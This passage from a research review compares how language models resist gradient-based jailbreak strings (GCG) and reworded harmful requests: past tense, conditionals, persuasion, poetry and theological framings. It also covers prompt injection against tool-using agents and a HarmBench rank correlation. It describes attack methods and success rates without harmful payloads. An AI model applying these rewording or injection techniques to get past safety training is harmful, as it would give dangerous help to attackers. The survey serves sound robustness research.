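|---|---|---|
| GCG string at the end | BEAST string at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG string at the end | Small models improved from above 95% ASR to below 75%; larger models gained less |
| GCG string at the end | GCG string inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of the protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
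| GCG string at the end | GCG string at the start | No size gained reliable protection |

The last two results are the most relevant to rewording. When the string was moved a little way into the prompt, large models resisted it better than small ones, so size did help models generalise from their training. But putting the same kind of string at the beginning defeated the training at every size, even though the search method and the rest of the prompt were the same. Howe and colleagues ran this last test only once per model because of the compute it required. If the result holds up, even resistance to GCG is partly resistance to strings in a particular place. A reworded request differs much more from the training examples, since it may contain no such string at all.

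Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power. For each model, they plotted the computing power an attack needed to reach a 2% success rate against the computing power used for adversarial training, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its computing power whenever the defender does. Every slope was below 1, so the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if a defender used four times as much computing power, the attacker would need only twice as much.

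The lines for larger models were, however, more favourable to the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than training it to resist. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The comparison is also between the compute for the whole of training and the compute for attacking a single prompt, although the defender trains only once and an attacker who needs a new string for every prompt has to repeat the search each time.

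### Strings transferred to larger models

Researchers don't have the weights of most commercial models, so they can test GCG on them only by transfer. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested AI agents this way. AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars.

The attack in this study is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent will read. For example, a user asks who is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the email. Sending an email is usually allowed, so the test measures whether an agent can ignore instructions from the wrong source, which is related to refusing harmful requests but is a different ability. A program can check whether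 the agent sent the email, so no judge has to interpret the response.

Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimise 15 tokens before the planted instruction and 15 after it. They ran 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, about ten times the budget of Tan and colleagues. Some strings targeted a single task, while others, called universal strings, had to work across many tasks. They then took strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, with these success rates:

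| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used to optimise the strings) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen models are modestly more robust. The drop from the first row to the second exaggerates this effect because they selected strings that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B. Across all tasks, without this selection, GCG succeeded against Qwen3-4B only 23% to 24% of the time. The step from 32 to 235 billion parameters is a fairer test of size because neither model was used to choose the strings. Over that step, single-task success barely changed and universal success fell by about six points.

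The much larger drop occurs outside the Qwen family, but it is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. A direct attack tries each candidate string on the target model and keeps the ones that bring that model closer to complying. A transferred string was selected this way on a different model. If it fails, that string doesn't work on the new model, but the researcher has not searched for one that does. A failed direct attack rules out many more strings, including those that looked most promising for that model.

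How well an attack transfers also depends on how similar the two models are, which is why Zou and colleagues warned against ranking models by transfer success. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ from Qwen in developer and training as well as in capability, so strings tuned to Qwen might fail on them even if both were easy to attack directly.

When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, they succeeded in about 5% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for transferred GCG strings. With four separate attempts per task, the universal version of TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. These results show that failed transfer was a poor guide to whether GPT-5 would follow planted instructions. They don't prove that an effective GCG string exists for GPT-5, because TAP writes ordinary sentences.

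### Real resistance or a weak search

Even a direct attack may fail only because its search was weak. Before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues found that the ARCA attack had an 8% success rate on Vicuna but obtained toxic output in 61% of attempts on LLaMA, a related chat model with no specific safety training. Safety training therefore seemed to have made Vicuna robust. GCG's later success suggests that Vicuna resisted ARCA mostly because ARCA's search was limited. The decline with model size could have the same cause.

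Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that white-box attacks on image models could generally break any undefended model, whatever its size, so a low success rate was a sign that a defence might be working. Gradient-based attacks on text often succeed well under 100% of the time even when there is no defence, so a low rate on a large model is much harder to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that current automatic attacks make language models look more robust than they are.

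Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and describe discrete searches of this kind as close to random. Hofer and colleagues tested almost exactly that claim by replacing GCG's gradient-based shortlist with randomly chosen tokens and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient-based version about 25%. Testing many candidates and keeping the best one still worked, but the gradients added no measurable benefit. This may not hold for every task, since Howe and colleagues treat GCG as a stronger attack than random tokens on their classifiers. Still, when GCG fails against a model, that doesn't necessarily show that the model resists attacks aimed at its weak points, because the gradients may not have revealed them.

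The clearest example of gradients misleading a search comes from diffusion language models. Most chatbots write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a response made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of similar size. It used a GCG-style search to look for strings of four to eight tokens that would make the models answer trivia questions incorrectly.

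The search reduced accuracy by 0.44 on LLaMA-3-8B and 0.25 on Qwen2.5-7B, the two ordinary models. It mostly failed against the diffusion models, where accuracy fell by 0.05 on Dream-7B and rose by 0.02 on LLaDA-8B. Small gradients don't explain this, since the diffusion model's gradients were similar in size to the ordinary model's in one pair and about five times larger in the other. The search mostly failed because the gradients on the diffusion models kept changing direction. The attack made steady progress on the ordinary models, but its score jumped up and down on the diffusion models.

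Yadav and colleagues attribute this to how diffusion models learn. In training, a random selection of tokens is hidden and the model learns to restore them, so the loss is an average over many selections. To save memory, the attack estimated the gradient from a single random selection at each step. A token swap that looked good with one set of hidden tokens could therefore look bad with the next. Averaging over more selections would make the estimate less noisy and might improve the attack, but it would take more computation.

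Yadav and colleagues limit their conclusion to short strings and a small budget of 50 steps. An attack they cite supports that caution: it was designed for diffusion models and obtains harmful output almost every time. They also tested the models on 32 kinds and levels of ordinary noise, such as typing errors and missing words. LLaDA usually coped better than LLaMA-3, but Dream was no better than Qwen2.5 on two sets of questions and worse on the third, which tested mathematics. Typing errors are not paraphrases, but Dream's results show that a model can resist gradient-based strings without being unusually robust to other changes in its input.

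The results from diffusion models don't show that the same thing happens in large chatbots, and the comparison held size roughly constant. But they do affect how to interpret Tan and colleagues' explanation for their results. If larger models resist GCG because their loss landscapes are more irregular, then the irregularity is hindering the search, and a better search may still find strings that work. The smooth gains that Howe and colleagues saw from longer attacks also suggest that such strings exist, since a model with no successful strings would not become easier to break as the search continued. Safety training may still make them rarer, as the refusal results suggest. But *Claudini* reports that better optimisers have already raised success rates on open models, including ones with 20 and 70 billion parameters.

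## Experiments that reword harmful requests

If resistance to gradient-based attacks and resistance to rewording were the same property, models that withstand GCG should also refuse reworded harmful requests. Researchers have tested this with changes ranging from a different verb tense to a mock theological debate. Most models answer some reworded requests that they refuse when asked plainly, but how often they do this differs greatly between developers, and several older tricks no longer work.

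### Changing the tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested one of the smallest changes by having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. "Explain how to fold a paper crane" might become "How did people use to fold paper cranes?" They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as a success if any reply was unsafe. They judged the replies with GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple set of rules.

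The eight models in the main experiment are now old, but the results drew attention to how little rewording an attack could need. According to the GPT-4 judge, GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and, after repeated attempts, 88% of the past-tense ones. A single attempt was enough for 57%, so repetition explains only part of the increase. Under the Llama-3 judge, which required specific harmful details, the past-tense rate after repeated attempts was 65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% under the GPT-4 judge. Llama-3 8B, which had extra instructions to refuse harmful requests, went from 0% to 27%.

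Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried GCG strings that other researchers had optimised on Vicuna, one for each request. These are the success rates under the Llama-3 judge:

| Model | Direct request | Transferred GCG string | Past tense, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 65% |

GPT-4o, the newer model, resisted the strings almost completely but was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to requests in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers can patch known attacks and still leave a model open to new ones. The 1% success rate is for transferred strings, though, so strings optimized against GPT-4o itself might still work. Vicuna's link to ChatGPT may also explain why its strings worked on GPT-3.5.

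R2D2 is an open model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. GPT-4 judged that it complied with 98% of the past-tense requests, the highest rate of the eight models. It also complied with 23% of the direct requests, so it did not refuse reliably even before the requests were reworded.

To test whether the past tense mattered, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with the future tense. The success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell to 61% on GPT-4o, 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exception was R2D2, where the future tense did better than the past tense under two of the three judges. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

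Rewording requests in the past tense worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because these requests contain telltale words that remain when the tense changes. It also sometimes failed on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that glorifies a particular event. One would expect this, because a question about how people used to do something can draw out general know-how but no longer asks the model to write a specific text.

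OpenAI's first reasoning models did little better. The attack success rate reached 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview under the GPT-4 judge, and 50% on both under the Llama-3 judge. Many of the replies were too general to be much use to an attacker, a safety gain that the success rate doesn't reflect. The filter OpenAI had placed in front of these models was also weaker against past-tense requests, blocking an average of 27% of them compared with 78% of the direct ones.

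The failure was easy to remove. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied how much ordinary conversation they mixed in:

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense ASR (GPT-4 judge) | Refusals of harmless but borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
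| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse these questions, so its original safety training had probably not covered them. This fits the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues proposed. However, the lightest training that stopped the attack also made the model refuse about one in five harmless requests.

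### Separating grammar from history

The past-tense rewrites changed the tense and also turned commands into questions. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Mood Matters*. They started with the same 100 requests, all phrased as commands, and had a model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms. For the paper crane, these would include a present-tense question ("How do people fold a paper crane?") and a conditional ("If someone wanted to fold a paper crane, how would they do it?"). Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing pure paraphrase, although the conditional also makes the request sound hypothetical.

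Klerings and colleagues tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two from each of eight families. They tried each version of a request, including the original command, ten times. The conditional was the most effective form on every model. Compared with the command, it raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on Tulu-3 70B, the smallest increase, and by 71 points on Apertus 8B, the largest.

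A smaller test on Gemma-2 2B measured the effect of each change separately. With one answer per request, the model complied with none of the 100 commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 12 of the future-tense questions, 17 of the past-tense questions and 24 of the conditionals. Turning the command into a question therefore accounted for most of the past-tense effect on this model. A present-tense question adds no historical context, purpose or role, so refusal can fail under paraphrase alone.

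The data that developers use to turn a base model into a chatbot may cause this weakness, because most of its prompts are commands. In the data for three open model families, Klerings and colleagues found that 59% to 87% of user prompts ended with a command, depending on the family and training stage. The safety examples for two of the families, Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, had a more even mix of commands and questions, but they think the commands in the rest of the data outweighed them. They then trained two versions of Llama-3.1 8B from its base model, one with safety examples phrased only as commands and one with examples in several forms. With ten attempts per request, the varied examples reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 8% on conditionals and from 58% to 10% on past-tense questions. General abilities did not suffer, but the success rate on plain commands rose from 0% to 23%, possibly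 because the model saw fewer refusals of commands in training. As with the past-tense fine-tuning, protection depended on which forms appeared in training.

Tense still made a difference on commercial models from late 2025. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 prompts about crimes and misconduct in Nigeria and put each into English and Hausa in several tenses. Across both languages, 60.0% of replies to the present-tense prompts were unsafe, compared with 84.4% for the past tense and 42.8% for the future. In English alone, the unsafe shares were:

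| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |

Some of the prompts are mild, such as one about cheating in an exam, and the models often answered them without any change of tense, so the differences between tenses are more informative than the absolute numbers. The future tense made these models safer than the present tense did, whereas in the earlier study it made every model less safe. One possible reason is that Said and Sani's example of a present-tense prompt is already close to a question. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared questions with commands, so their future-tense results would have included the effect of phrasing a request as a question.

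The past tense also works better than the future tense on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (2026) tested past-tense requests on three of them. With the largest number of attempts, these requests succeeded on 41% of prompts to GPT-Image-2, compared with 20% for the future tense.

Another small change keeps the task the same but removes the words that make it sound criminal. *Intent Laundering* (2026) did this to two standard sets of harmful requests and tested ten models. The average success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench. The study concludes that models refuse mainly because of such words. That follows only if the rewritten requests are as clearly harmful as the originals, which is harder to guarantee when removing words than when changing grammar, because removing a word like "steal" can leave a request that many people would make for good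 reasons.

### Giving the model a reason

Persuasion, unlike a change of grammar, adds an argument or a social cue in favour of complying. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School, tested seven classic persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, including appeals to authority and to shared identity. The techniques raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

In a larger follow-up experiment, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), the same researchers asked three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a matching control of similar length, tone and context without the persuasion technique. This design is more careful than that of most jailbreak studies, which compare a long rewritten prompt with a short blunt one. Across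 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

The most effective technique, commitment, raised compliance from 47% to 83%. It asks an easier question before the real one, so it is a short conversation rather than a rewording. The other six techniques raised compliance by about 12 points on average. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although they all asked about the same six substances. The setting of a request could therefore matter more than the persuasion Meincke and colleagues added to it.

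The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which makes an effect easier to detect but means that these rates aren't general failure rates. The first study also used an easier request, asking the model to insult the user, so the smaller increase in the second study doesn't prove that reasoning helps.

The most recent models in these experiments are from Anthropic. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack succeeded only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. The attacks fall into four groups:

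| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed obfuscation applies the same transformation to every request. The six transformations tested include codes and ciphers, as well as two reframings, a well-known role-play prompt and a request to write an encyclopedia article. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, all six together produced 80 confirmed harmful responses from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5, so the two reframings must have failed almost every time. The models resisted these reframings, which have circulated for years, but were more vulnerable to ones that another model wrote for the particular request.

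*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a similar difference on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Four older jailbreaks succeeded on none of 50 requests, while the study's new attack succeeded on 38%. Filters stopped some of the older attacks before the model processed them, which may partly explain why none succeeded.

Fable 5 resisted both persuasion and TAP better than Opus 4.8 did, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worse than either. When Franco combined the two attacks, they succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The models were also weak in different areas. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware, while Fable 5.1 failed on none. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many judges must agree, but Fable 5 was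 the safest whatever the number.

Some of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying, since it returned a non-empty response to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that received a response, TAP succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%, in the order of the table), but persuasion success rates still differed, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. An empty reply is safe, so the rates across all attempts better indicate what an attacker would obtain. The rates among answered attempts suggest that the models differ more in their resistance to persuasive framing than in their resistance to repeated search.

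The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a flaw because Franco changed the model that writes the attacks. Franco used a version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, this was no longer the strongest attacker available, so Franco switched to a similarly modified Qwen3.8-27B. The new attacker may simply have written better prompts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets and found that more capable models were better attackers.

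Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved every attack by about the same amount. Instead, persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while TAP's success rate less than doubled overall and fell by about half on requests involving child safety. These results are good evidence that the target made some difference. But a better attacker might well help persuasion more than TAP, because persuasion gets only one attempt and TAP can recover from a poor one. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 does not have this problem.

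Some newer models resist PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request after each refusal, much better than their predecessors. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most resistant. GPT-4o scored 5 and GPT-5 scored 75, while Claude 3.5 scored 41 and Claude 4.5 scored 96. Gemini 3 scored only 20, so not all developers have reached similar resistance.

### Poems, theology and bureaucratic prose

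The most extensive rewordings give a request a new literary form. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems that each express a harmful request through imagery and end with an explicit instruction. Their harmless example describes a baker's secret oven and ends by asking how to make a layer cake. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models, and 62% of the replies were unsafe.

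Twenty poems by skilled writers are a small sample, so the researchers also had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a public benchmark into verse. The average attack success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse, but the increase varied widely by developer. The rate went from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, compared with 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. For one Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was slightly lower in verse, so "universal" is too strong a word for the attack.

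Several of the same researchers extended the idea in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, published in 2026. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, took requests from the same public benchmark and rewrote them in five styles:

- a science-fiction tale for the model to analyse
- bureaucratic prose for it to translate into plain language
- a fragmented text for it to interpret
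- a theological debate for it to resolve
- a rambling memoir for it to psychoanalyse

One experiment tested harmful requests, both in their original wording and rewritten in different styles, on 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Requests rewritten as a theological debate succeeded most often, at about 65%, and those rewritten as a memoir least often, at about 37%.

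Scores again varied widely between models, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's models had the lowest average, 16.7%. OpenAI's and Qwen's averaged about 42%, and several other developers' models averaged above 65%. Every developer's models did worse on the rewritten requests than on the originals, so a low score on plainly worded requests did not guarantee a low score on rewritten ones.

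Galisai and colleagues give the overall success rate as 55.75% in some places and 55.14% in others, and the increase over the original requests as 51.9 or 51.3 points. Their list of models includes GPT-5.4 nano, but the results have MiniMax M2.7 instead. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding. More importantly, the researchers told the judges to call a response unsafe whenever they were uncertain, which may have raised the rates. The judges also saw only the response, not the request, so they assessed whether the text was harmful but not whether it answered the original question.

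Galisai and colleagues describe the result as a lack of "stylistic robustness", but they also added a task to each rewritten text, such as interpretation or translation. They chose these tasks to compete with the model's reasons to refuse. By the definitions used here, all five styles are reframings. A model may fail because it doesn't recognise the harmful request in unfamiliar prose, or because it recognises the request and completes the literary task anyway. The benchmark results don't show which of these happened. A useful control would be the same text without the task, or the same task with the request in plain words.

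### Whether larger models do better

Larger models don't consistently resist rewording either better or worse than smaller ones. The best direct evidence comes from models of different sizes within a family. For verse and for the humanities styles, the published results allow these comparisons, with the smaller model first:

| Family | ASR in verse | ASR in humanities styles |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20B: 23.3%; 120B: 8.9% | 20B: 59.5%; 120B: 55.6% |
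| Llama 4 | Scout: 49.6%; Maverick: 43.4% | Scout: 61.5%; Maverick: 63.6% |
| GPT-5 and 5.4 | GPT-5 nano: 1.5%; GPT-5: 6.1% | GPT-5.4 mini: 22.5%; GPT-5.4: 30.2% |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 0.6%; Sonnet 4.5: 9.7% | Sonnet 4.6: 9.2%; Opus 4.6: 15.6% |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash-Lite: 64.8%; 2.5 Pro: 66.7% | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 77.5%; 3.1 Pro: 73.2% |

The larger model did better in the gpt-oss family and worse in the GPT-5 and Claude families. The other results are close or mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their commercial models, so their size order is inferred from how the companies position them. A developer may also train its small and large models differently for safety.

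Bisconti and colleagues' results do not support their claim that smaller models consistently refuse more often than larger ones from the same developer. Their clearest example is the GPT-5 family, in which none of the 20 handwritten poems succeeded against the smallest model, one (5%) succeeded against the middle model and two (10%) against the largest. On the same poems, gpt-oss-120b was safer than gpt-oss-20b, and the two Llama 4 models were equal. Bisconti and colleagues do acknowledge that the developer predicted vulnerability better than size did.

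They suggest that a small model may not understand a metaphor well enough to find the request inside it, or may refuse when a text confuses it. This is close to Wei and colleagues' argument that greater size could make mismatched generalisation worse. If a failure to understand explains the GPT-5 results, the smallest model's low score partly reflects limited ability. A model that writes about baking because it missed the request has not resisted the attack in the sense that matters to a developer.

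The effect of model size is equally mixed for smaller changes of wording. Klerings and colleagues found that the difference between commands and conditionals grew with size in three of the eight families they tested, Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek. In the past-tense study, the attack success rates under the Llama-3 judge were 66% for GPT-4o mini and 65% for GPT-4o. In aiXamine's tests with PAIR, gpt-oss-120b scored 88 and gpt-oss-20b scored 72, but the two sizes of Qwen3.5 tested scored 98 and 99. *JailBound* (2026), which optimises jailbreak prompts automatically, found that the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series were neither the smallest nor the largest.

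The persuasion experiments provide limited evidence on how model size affects vulnerability. Meincke and colleagues did not compare sizes within a model family. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) used persuasion in four Indian languages and succeeded on 46.8% of attempts against Llama-3.3-70B, which shows that a fairly large model can be vulnerable, but not that its size had any effect. *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) compared models from 7 to 32 billion parameters under psychological manipulation and reports that vulnerability levelled off or rose slightly with size. It attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions, including instructions to adopt a personality that the attacker can exploit.

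Persuasion can also affect larger models more than smaller ones when the request is harmless. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to answers that language models were grading. Llama 3.1 70B changed its scores more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o was more susceptible than GPT-4o mini. But the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B was also highly susceptible, so susceptibility did not rise steadily with size. Inflating a grade is a different failure from giving dangerous instructions, and safety training may have little effect on it.

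The main evidence that stronger models resist rewording comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who found that attack success dropped sharply once the target model was more capable than the attacker. Capability usually increases with size, so a test that uses one attacker for every target will tend to make larger models look more resistant. As with short GCG runs on large models, a low success rate may reflect a weak attack. Larger models could therefore be more vulnerable to skilled human writers even though the results with automated rewriting are roughly flat. The handwritten poems offer a small test of that possibility, and there too the larger model did worse in some families and better in others.

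## Both kinds of attack tried on the same systems

To find out whether models that resist GCG also tend to resist rewording, researchers need to run both attacks on the same models. Comparing results from separate studies isn't enough, because the models, requests and judges differ. The paired tests so far suggest a modest positive correlation, but much of it may come from how readily each model answers harmful requests without any attack.

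### HarmBench

HarmBench is the largest early test of both kinds of attack on the same systems. Mazeika and colleagues tried 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Of the 400 text requests, 200 are plain, 100 come with supporting context and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Outside the copyright category, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does it badly, so a model cannot look safe merely because it is incompetent.

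Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all of them. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes within six families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness. For example, GCG succeeded 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% of the time on the three sizes of Llama 2, from smallest to largest. Robustness varied much more between families, so the researchers concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. The exception was copyrighted text, which the largest models reproduced more often, perhaps because the smaller ones were unable to.

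This seems to conflict with the studies in which GCG worked less well on larger models. Differences in the range of model sizes may explain part of the conflict. The declines within the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families began at or below 1 billion parameters, whereas HarmBench has no model smaller than 7 billion.

### A rank correlation from the HarmBench results

Mazeika and colleagues do not report a correlation between attacks, so the one below is a new calculation from their results. It compares GCG with PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request, and covers the 19 models that have results for both.

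Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two measurements rank the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest ASR, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Models with equal rates share a rank.

| Model | GCG ASR | PAIR ASR | GCG rank | PAIR rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
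| R2D2 | 5.5% | 48.0% | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.0% | 15.0% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.5% | 14.5% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 57.3% | 5 | 17 | 144 |
| Orca 2 13B | 50.7% | 55.8% | 6 | 15 | 81 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 56.8% | 7 | 16 | 81 |
| Qwen 7B | 59.2% | 50.2% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Koala 7B | 60.5% | 49.0% | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 61.5% | 37.3% | 10 | 4 | 36 |
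| Koala 13B | 61.8% | 52.8% | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 62.3% | 52.3% | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen 14B | 62.9% | 46.0% | 13 | 5 | 64 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 53.5% | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Starling 7B | 66.0% | 58.3% | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 66.3% | 52.5% | 16 | 11.5 | 20.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.0% | 47.5% | 17 | 6 | 121 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 58.8% | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8% | 52.5% | 19 | 11.5 | 56.25 |

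The last column adds up to 668.5. With n = 19 models, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 4,011 / 6,840 ≈ 0.41

Models that resist GCG therefore tend to resist PAIR too, but the tendency is modest and uncertain. If the 19 models were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.05 to 0.73. The true uncertainty is greater because many of the models are closely related.

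The correlation depends mostly on the three Llama 2 models and falls to 0.07 without them. Replacing PAIR with the persuasion attack of Zeng and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.55 for all 19 models and 0.36 without Llama 2. Leaving out the most resistant family narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower any correlation, so these drops don't prove that the link exists only because of one family. But the other 16 models provide little evidence of a link between resistance to GCG and resistance to PAIR. Leaving out only R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, has little effect on that correlation, giving 0.40.

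### What a positive correlation could mean

A shared mechanism inside the models would produce a positive correlation, but so would differences in how much effort developers put into safety. Suppose one company trains its model to refuse stories that contain harmful requests and to ignore strings of nonsense, while another company does neither. The first company's model will resist both attacks better, even if the two pieces of training have nothing in common. Across many such companies, the two kinds of resistance would be closely correlated.

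HarmBench reports how often each model complies when asked directly, which is a rough measure of this effort. The Llama 2 models complied with 0.8% to 2.8% of direct requests, and Zephyr with about 65%. Across the 19 models, the rank correlation between direct compliance and attack success is 0.87 for PAIR and 0.59 for GCG. The PAIR figures thus largely reflect how readily each model complied without an attack.

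Some models comply with so many direct requests that the idea of resistance to an attack makes little sense for them. SOLAR complied with 61.3% of direct requests, more than under either GCG or PAIR. Orca 2 7B complied with about 39% of direct requests, so its fairly low rate of 46.0% under GCG is weak evidence of resistance. A low GCG score for such a model may mean that the added string interfered with a request the model would otherwise have answered.

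The partial correlation between GCG and PAIR, controlling for direct compliance, is about −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. This adjustment may remove too much, because direct compliance is an imperfect measure of safety effort and would itself reflect any shared mechanism that makes a model refuse. Still, HarmBench provides no good evidence that the two kinds of resistance are correlated among models with similar basic safety training.

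The commercial models show a similar pattern by developer, with Anthropic's Claude 2 resisting both attacks better than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. GCG strings optimised on other models succeeded on 2.7% of attempts against Claude 2 and 22.3% against GPT-4 Turbo, while PAIR succeeded on 4.8% and 33.0% respectively. A general difference in the developers' safety work would be enough to explain both gaps.

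Defending against one attack can also weaken the link between the two kinds of resistance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of a set of GCG strings on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after researchers released them, probably because of safety patches. Blocking published strings in this way improves a model's GCG score but may not change how it handles a reworded request.

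### Attacks under the same limit

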